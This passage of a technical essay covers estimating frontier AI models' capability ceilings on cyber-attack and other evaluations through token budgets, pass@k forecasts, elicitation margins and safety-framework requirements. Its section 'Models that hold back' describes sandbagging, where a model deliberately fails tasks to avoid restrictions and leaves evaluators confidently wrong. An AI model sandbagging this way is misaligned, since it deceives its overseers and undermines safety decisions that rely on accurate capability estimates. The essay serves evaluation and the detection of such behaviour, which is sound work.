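| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the tokens helped most on the exam and the health questions, which involve no tools. On HealthBench, though, an answer counted as a success if it scored above the median, so a single-attempt success rate near 50% is partly a result of that definition. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so its 2.8-point difference is about a third of one problem.

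Short attempts also need enough tokens to make progress. Ten short attempts overtook one long one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the tokens across attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An attacker who has enough compute for ten full-length attempts can make them all without shortening any.

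On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers within an attempt added 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each one was correct, and nine without it. The version with feedback is more realistic for an attacker who can run each exploit and see whether it works.

### Where the cyber curves flattened

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed results on hacking tasks, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed. They tested models from before November 2025 and models from that month on private tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both generations improved with the larger limits, but the newer models improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

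The success rates AISI measured rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token limit. Its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure the rates precisely.

AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on short hacking tasks from about two hours to 14. The horizon also grew about 60% faster from one model to the next at the higher limit.

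Low token limits affect the hardest tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Some published scores come from tests run under limits that AISI knows to be low. AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token cap for one series of tests because without it the models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. The cap makes sense for comparing models over time, but a score obtained under it is a poor basis for estimating a ceiling.

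For the benchmark study, AISI's researchers also checked whether each curve was still rising at the token limit. The HealthBench curves had flattened for all six models within the usual 16,000 tokens. The Terminal-Bench curves were still rising at 10 million tokens for all six, and the curves for 71 hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million for all ten models tested.

But their test for a rising curve is easy to pass. It requires a gain of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 in total, two new successes during that doubling are enough.

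On The Last Ones, a simulated cyber attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest after completing few steps and the newest, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, after completing nearly all of them. In April, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau among seven models on The Last Ones and one other simulated attack, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens.

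By contrast, MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. Both results could be right, because the point at which a curve flattens depends on the tasks, and 100 million tokens may be too few to reach that point on a long attack.

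A curve can also flatten because of a single obstacle. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a result doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Better planning software might help in the second case, so an evaluator should try it before treating the stall as a limit.

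### One model's zero and its successor

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models on the simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never got in. GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

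Twelve failures in a row would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success probability of up to 22%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes imply a success probability above 76% at the same confidence. No method for extrapolating from the older model's failures could have predicted this, because a new model has its own success probability on each task.

Shorter tests gave little warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Small differences like these compound over a long attack. A model that passes each of 40 steps 94% of the time completes all of them only 8% of the time.

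Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. AISI's network was also hardened, though the targets differed and a setup error in AISI's test gave the models more internal access than intended. An evaluator with only Irregular's result might have concluded that the model couldn't break into hardened networks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's zero also applies to only one setup. AISI said the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The two later models' results show how much a time limit can matter. Constantin reported that the median time to get in was 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes into failures.

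A smaller update can also take a model from no successes on a task to at least one. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed both that attack and The Last Ones.

Partial progress gives earlier warning than completion rates. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten. An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks would have seen the success rate jump from zero to 30%, with no earlier sign that models were getting closer.

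### Models that hold back

So far we have assumed that the model is trying to succeed. A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, for example because it learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions.

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks on any attempt and a 10% chance for each of another 30, and the last 30 are impossible. If it tries its best, it will almost certainly solve 70 tasks with 100 attempts at each. If it deliberately fails the middle 30, the curve levels off at 40 within about ten attempts.

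More sampling then makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. After 100 failures on one of those 30 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is 3%. After 1,000 failures it is 0.3%, although the model could succeed 10% of the time with better elicitation. Fitting a difficulty distribution would also place these tasks among the very hard or impossible ones, and a backtest would look excellent because the forecast of no further successes would keep being correct.

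Sampling does help if the model holds back inconsistently. If it makes an honest effort in a random 1% of attempts at those 30 tasks, its measured success probability on each is 0.1%. A thousand attempts per task would then solve about 19 of the 30. If it instead fails half of all attempts at random, regardless of the task, the evaluator needs only about twice as many attempts to reach the same pass@k.

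Further training is a more direct remedy. Researchers have tested it on models they had trained to hide an ability, often by performing well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples without the password often restored most of the hidden performance, sometimes on kinds of task the examples didn't cover. This works because the examples only have to make the model use a skill it already has.

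A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had been underperforming, since training can also teach something new. To check, the evaluator can give the same training to a similar model known to perform at its full ability. If that model gains 3 points and the tested model gains 30, hidden ability is the more likely explanation.

The method requires correct examples, which may not exist for tasks that no expert can do. Training that rewards successes can't work on a model that always fails on purpose, because there are no successes to reward. Researchers had also trained the models in these experiments to hold back in a simple way. A model that holds back for strategic reasons might be harder to change, so a failed attempt to recover hidden ability is weaker evidence than a successful one.

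### Knowledge that sampling doesn't reach

A model can also unintentionally fail to state something it knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared what three open models express in their outputs with what their internal activity reveals. It measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how well correct answers were ranked above incorrect ones. The outward measure ranked answers by signals such as the probability the model assigned to each, while the inward measure used a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct.

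The internal measure of knowledge was about 40% higher on average. In some cases, a ranking based on the model's internal activity put the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who relied on sampling would reasonably conclude that the model didn't know the answer.

The gap matters because a different setup could close it. An attacker with a list of candidate answers from a textbook or another model only needs the model to pick the right one. An attacker with access to the model's weights could train a classifier like the one in the study. Species estimates such as KnowSum can't detect this knowledge, because they extrapolate from answers that turned up at least once.

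The study covers short factual questions and fairly small models. Recognising a correct fact is also much easier than carrying out a long procedure, so the gap may be a different size on dangerous tasks.

### Testing several setups

Since one curve doesn't bound another, the evaluator has to draw several and see how much the best result still improves:

1. State the attacker's budget and the changes the attacker could make, including further training if the weights will be public.
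2. Set aside some tasks for developing the setups. Prompts and tools tuned on the test tasks may work only on those tasks.
3. Start with a plain setup and add one change at a time, such as longer attempts, better tools, feedback or fine-tuning.
4. Run every setup on the same test tasks and plot successes against total spending, because an attempt in one setup may cost 50 times as much as in another.
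5. Forecast each curve to the attacker's budget, using the same method for all.
6. Rerun the setup that looks best with fresh attempts. If five setups are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 3 points, the highest will be about 3.5 points too high on average.
7. Continue until several different kinds of change have stopped helping.

A worked example shows why the kind of change matters. The figures show how many of 100 tasks each setup solves for the same spending.

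| Setup | Solved by this setup | Solved by this or any earlier setup |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain | 41 | 41 |
| Longer attempts | 48 | 52 |
| Better tools added | 55 | 60 |
| Better prompts added | 57 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning added | 66 | 71 |

Fine-tuning added nine tasks in the fifth setup, even though better prompts had added only two in the fourth. The apparent levelling off after the fourth setup showed only that better prompts could add little more. No statistical law predicts the gain from the next elicitation idea the way success probabilities predict the gain from another attempt, so the evaluator can't estimate an asymptote by fitting a curve to these five results.

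The last column is larger because a change that helps on most tasks can hurt on others. AISI found a similar pattern between models, with newer ones doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. An attacker can also keep using the older setups. But the total of 71 overstates what an attacker could achieve with the budget for one setup, because reaching it requires running all five.

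### Choosing the margin

Someone will usually find a better setup than the evaluator's best, so the estimate needs a margin for better elicitation. A confidence interval from one setup covers only chance variation under that setup and can't provide this margin.

The best justification for adding a margin for better elicitation would be a record of how wrong earlier estimates were. To build this record, the evaluator reruns models tested a year ago with today's best setup and compares the results with the original forecasts. Suppose better setups eventually solved 15%, 20% and 35% of the tasks that three earlier forecasts had predicted would stay unsolved. If the new forecast is 60 tasks out of 100, an evaluator allowing for the largest of those gaps would add 35% of the remaining 40, or 14 tasks, for an estimate of 74.

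Three cases are too few for much confidence. If the new gap comes from the same distribution as the old ones, it has a one in four chance of exceeding the largest of those three. With n earlier cases the chance is 1/(n + 1), so getting it down to 5% requires 19 earlier cases. Few evaluators will have that many comparable tests.

The new gap may also be larger than the old ones. Newer models gained more from extra tokens in AISI's tests, so a margin based on older models will probably be too small. Gains also vary widely between models. On FrontierMath, a higher token limit raised scores by an average of 11.7 points, with a spread of 11 points either side, so the average alone is a poor margin.

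The evaluator can also set the margin by treating better elicitation as a larger budget. If improved tools have typically been worth ten times as many attempts, the evaluator reads the curve at ten times the attacker's budget. For the Beta(0.3, 3) example, this raises the estimate for 100 attempts from 67% to 83%. This method is easy to explain and can also account for falling prices, but it cannot raise the estimate above the old curve's asymptote. In the debugger example, the old curve would give at most four flaws at any budget, while the new setup found almost seven in 100 attempts.

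When there is no such record, a second team can provide some evidence by working with the same model, tasks and budget, but without knowing the first team's setup. The second team may solve tasks that the first didn't. The margin should be at least as large as this difference, since both teams may have overlooked the same idea.

The size of the margin needed depends on how long the estimate must hold. A developer that controls access can test again when a better tool appears and restrict the model if the result is worse than expected. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, so the margin has to cover every setup anyone will ever try.

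## Reporting the estimate and using it in a safety decision

An evaluator may end up with a measured success rate, a range, a forecast and a margin for the same model. Someone who reads only that "the model can solve 86% of these tasks" can't tell whether the evaluator measured that rate or calculated it from a fitted curve.

### Three kinds of statement

In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh ask evaluators to report three things separately:

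- The measured result, which is pass@k for k up to the number of attempts at each task. Evaluators should state exactly what they measured and how they sampled it.
- The range of answers that the data allow at larger k, with no assumed shape for the difficulty distribution.
- Any forecast from a statistical model, with its assumptions and the result of a backtest.

The range of values consistent with the data shows how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. A forecast of 67% hardly depends on the assumed shape if the range is 66% to 68%, but a forecast of 86% depends mostly on it if the range is 38% to 100%.

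Evaluators should also state whether a 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value or a 95% chance of containing every value that would remain possible even with unlimited tasks. The second kind is usually wider.

### Forty tasks and a threshold of 60%

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards if an attacker could use its model to solve 60% of a large class of hacking tasks. The attacker can make up to 5,000 attempts at each task. An evaluator draws 40 tasks at random from the class, and the model makes 50 attempts at each. It solves 22 of the 40 tasks at least once.

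The measured pass@50 is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 71%. The evaluator also reports the $500 spent on each unsolved task, at $10 per attempt, and adds token counts, as Irregular suggests, because prices change. The attacker can spend $50,000 on each task.

The certificate that uses only the number of unsolved tasks assumes no difficulty distribution, and it puts the share solved within 5,000 attempts between 38% and nearly 100%. The lower end is the same as for 50 attempts because further attempts can't undo a success.

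Suppose the success counts are best fitted by Beta(0.25, 2.5). This distribution has an average success probability of 9% and leaves 45% of tasks unsolved after 50 attempts, which matches the observed 18 out of 40. Under this distribution, 86% of tasks would be solved within 5,000 attempts. As a backtest, the evaluator fits a beta distribution to only the first five attempts at each task and forecasts that 51% of tasks will be solved by the 50th attempt, close to the actual 55%. However, this backtest extrapolates tenfold, while the forecast for 5,000 attempts extrapolates a hundredfold. The evaluator can't backtest a hundredfold extrapolation with only 50 attempts per task, because the fit would have to use half an attempt per task.

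Finally, the evaluator adds the margin for better elicitation. This is 35% of the remaining 14 points, using the same percentage as in the earlier example, so the evaluator reports 91%.

| Assumption about the unsolved tasks | Share solved within 5,000 attempts | Compared with 60% |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 38% to nearly 100% | Could be either |
| All impossible | 55% | Below |
| All impossible in this setup, plus the margin | 71% | Above |
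| Beta distribution | 86% | Above |
| Beta distribution, plus the margin | 91% | Above |

### Which assumption settles the decision

The decision doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the beta distribution. Starting from the measured 55%, an α of 0.1 instead of the fitted 0.25 would give a forecast of 72%. To bring the forecast below 60%, α would have to be under 0.026, about a tenth of the fitted value. Sampling error in the measured result doesn't change the decision either. If 62% of the class were unsolved after 50 attempts, the upper limit of the confidence interval, the fitted α would still give 81%. The fitted curve passes 60% at about 82 attempts per task, so the decision doesn't depend on the hundredfold extrapolation.

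The decision depends on whether the 18 unsolved tasks are impossible or only hard. The 60% threshold is 24 of the 40 tasks, so an attacker needs to solve only two of the 18 to reach it. To report that the model is below the threshold, the evaluator has to argue that an attacker with 5,000 attempts and better tools could solve at most one of them. The failures don't support that claim, because after 50 failures a task's success probability could still be as high as 5.8%, which would make success within 5,000 attempts almost certain. A better argument would be based on the tasks themselves, for example that most of the 18 need a secret key that no attacker could get.

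The evaluator can also test the assumption by making another 450 attempts at each of the 18 tasks, which would cost at most $81,000. If the beta distribution is right, the model should solve about eight of the tasks, and the chance that it solves fewer than two is less than 1 in 1,000. If it solved fewer than two, the 86% forecast would be badly wrong, and the evaluator would have much better grounds for treating the tasks as impossible in this setup.

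### Why the errors are lopsided

A measured success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because more attempts and better tools can only add to what the model has already done. If this bound is above the threshold, the model has crossed it, but a bound below the threshold doesn't rule that out.

In the example, the evaluator could use these 40 tasks to show that the model crosses the threshold. If further attempts raised the number of solved tasks to 31, the lower end of the 95% interval would be just above 60%, whatever the difficulty distribution.

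The same 40 tasks can't show that the ceiling is below 60%. Even if the evaluator made all 5,000 attempts at every task and the 18 stayed unsolved, the interval would still run from 38% to 71%. To bring its upper end below 60% with 55% of tasks solved, the evaluator would need about 400 tasks. Making 5,000 attempts at each of the roughly 180 unsolved tasks would cost about $9 million, and the result would cover only the setup tested.

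Some developers treat a model as over a threshold whenever they can't rule out that it is. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

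Caution was right in that case, but we can't tell from one case how often such warnings are false alarms. If developers applied the rule literally, they would treat nearly every model as over every threshold, because ruling out success within 1,000 attempts on a single task takes about 58,000 failures. Developers therefore have to judge how likely it is that a model has crossed a threshold, and evaluators can help by estimating that probability.

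Safeguards also cost money. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L in the event of a crossing, adding them is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing is above C/L. If C is $50 million and L is $1 billion, that threshold is 5%. To leave the safeguards out, the developer in the example would then need to be more than 95% sure that the attacker couldn't reach 60% of the class. If the safeguards would prevent only half of that loss, the developer would need to be more than 90% sure.

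### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with dangerous capabilities. According to the Commission, the Code is voluntary, and this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies can comply with the AI Act, the law behind the Code, in other ways. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

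Companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and must reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The setup must match both what relevant attackers could do and the tools the model will have in ordinary use. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long attempts and repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that lower scores.

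The chapter also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain the assumptions behind the estimate. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin, which should allow for factors such as under-elicitation, improvements after the test and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A margin based on past forecasting errors, like the 35% in the example, is a good way to allow for historical accuracy.

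Before release, the company reports its results to the EU's AI Office. It has to explain how it elicited and scored the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also has to justify releasing the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For the 40-task evaluation, one condition would be a tenfold fall in the price of an attempt, since the attacker could then buy 50,000 attempts with the same money. The company must update the report if extra computing power or new tools materially change what the model can do. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report at least every six months.

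These requirements are sensible, but the chapter sets no minimum number of attempts and allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate". So two companies could both follow it and publish results that nobody could compare.

### What developers' own frameworks require

OpenAI commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to treating the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and elicitation may reveal more capability. The company adds safety margins and has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

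OpenAI also holds that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold, even though passing them doesn't prove that it has. This is consistent with the lower-bound principle only if the evaluation is much easier than the real threat. Repeated failure at a step that every attack needs is useful evidence, but the evaluator still has to ask whether better elicitation would get the model past that step.

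According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first version of the policy had numerical rules, including using 1% of compute for elicitation and creating a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced these with more general requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It explained that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine exactly how large the buffer should be.

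That reason is fair, since long-range forecasts have done poorly, but outsiders can check a sixfold buffer more easily than an informal estimate. Version 3.4 has no specific rule on elicitation. Instead, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months that describes its evaluations, their results and its reasoning.

The policy does address expected capability for one threshold, on AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts a doubling in the rate of progress that it observes or expects, if automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

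For another threshold, on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives a rough idea of the attacker's budget by describing a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. At $10 per attempt, $2 million would buy 200,000 attempts, although the team could test only a few of the designs in a laboratory.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. In an earlier version, Google DeepMind planned to set an alert threshold on its evaluations to warn that a model may be approaching one of these levels. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added tracked capability levels in some areas to cover significant risks that may appear at lower levels of capability. Acting at a lower level has a similar effect to adding a margin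 to the estimate. In the example, the measured result alone would have triggered an alert set at 50%.

### What system cards report

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The attempt counts they disclose are low, at 50 or fewer in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison.

Irregular found that system cards typically report success rates with little or no information on cost, and named two exceptions. For CyberGym, a test of finding and triggering software flaws, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the success rate, the average cost of a trial and the average cost of a successful trial. An update to the card for GPT-5.2 gives the average cost per success on Irregular's own challenges. A reader can compare these costs with an attacker's budget, but an average over many tasks doesn't show how many of those tasks are nearly impossible.

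Developers could fill that gap by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task. In the 40-task example, this would take 40 pairs of numbers, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal what the tasks were. Anyone could then calculate pass@k for k up to 50, work out the range for larger k, and try a different forecast.

### Signs that an estimate should not be trusted

A reader should be wary of an estimated ceiling if any of these apply:

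- The evaluator doesn't state the number of attempts, the attacker's budget or the setup.
- The forecast reaches much further beyond the data than any backtest did.
- Two methods fit the record about equally well but give very different answers at the attacker's budget, or the evaluator tried only one.
- The evidence that a curve has levelled off comes from a plot with an ordinary axis, and the same curve is still rising on a logarithmic one.
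- The evaluator presents Chao's estimate, or the upper end of its confidence interval, as the most flaws there could be.
- Changing the result on two or three tasks, or removing a few findings that turned up only once, would reverse the decision.
- Nobody has checked that the unsolved tasks are solvable, or read the transcripts of the rare successes.
- Many of the failures were refusals, crashes or attempts that ran out of time or tokens.
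- Successes cluster on certain machines or days, or later attempts could see what earlier ones had done.
- The evaluator chose the forecasting method, or the rule for when two findings count as the same, after seeing the results.
- The last new kind of elicitation still solved several more tasks.
- A little fine-tuning raises the model's score far more than it raises the score of a similar model known to be trying its best.
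- Since the test, prices have fallen sharply or someone has released a much better tool for the same kind of task.
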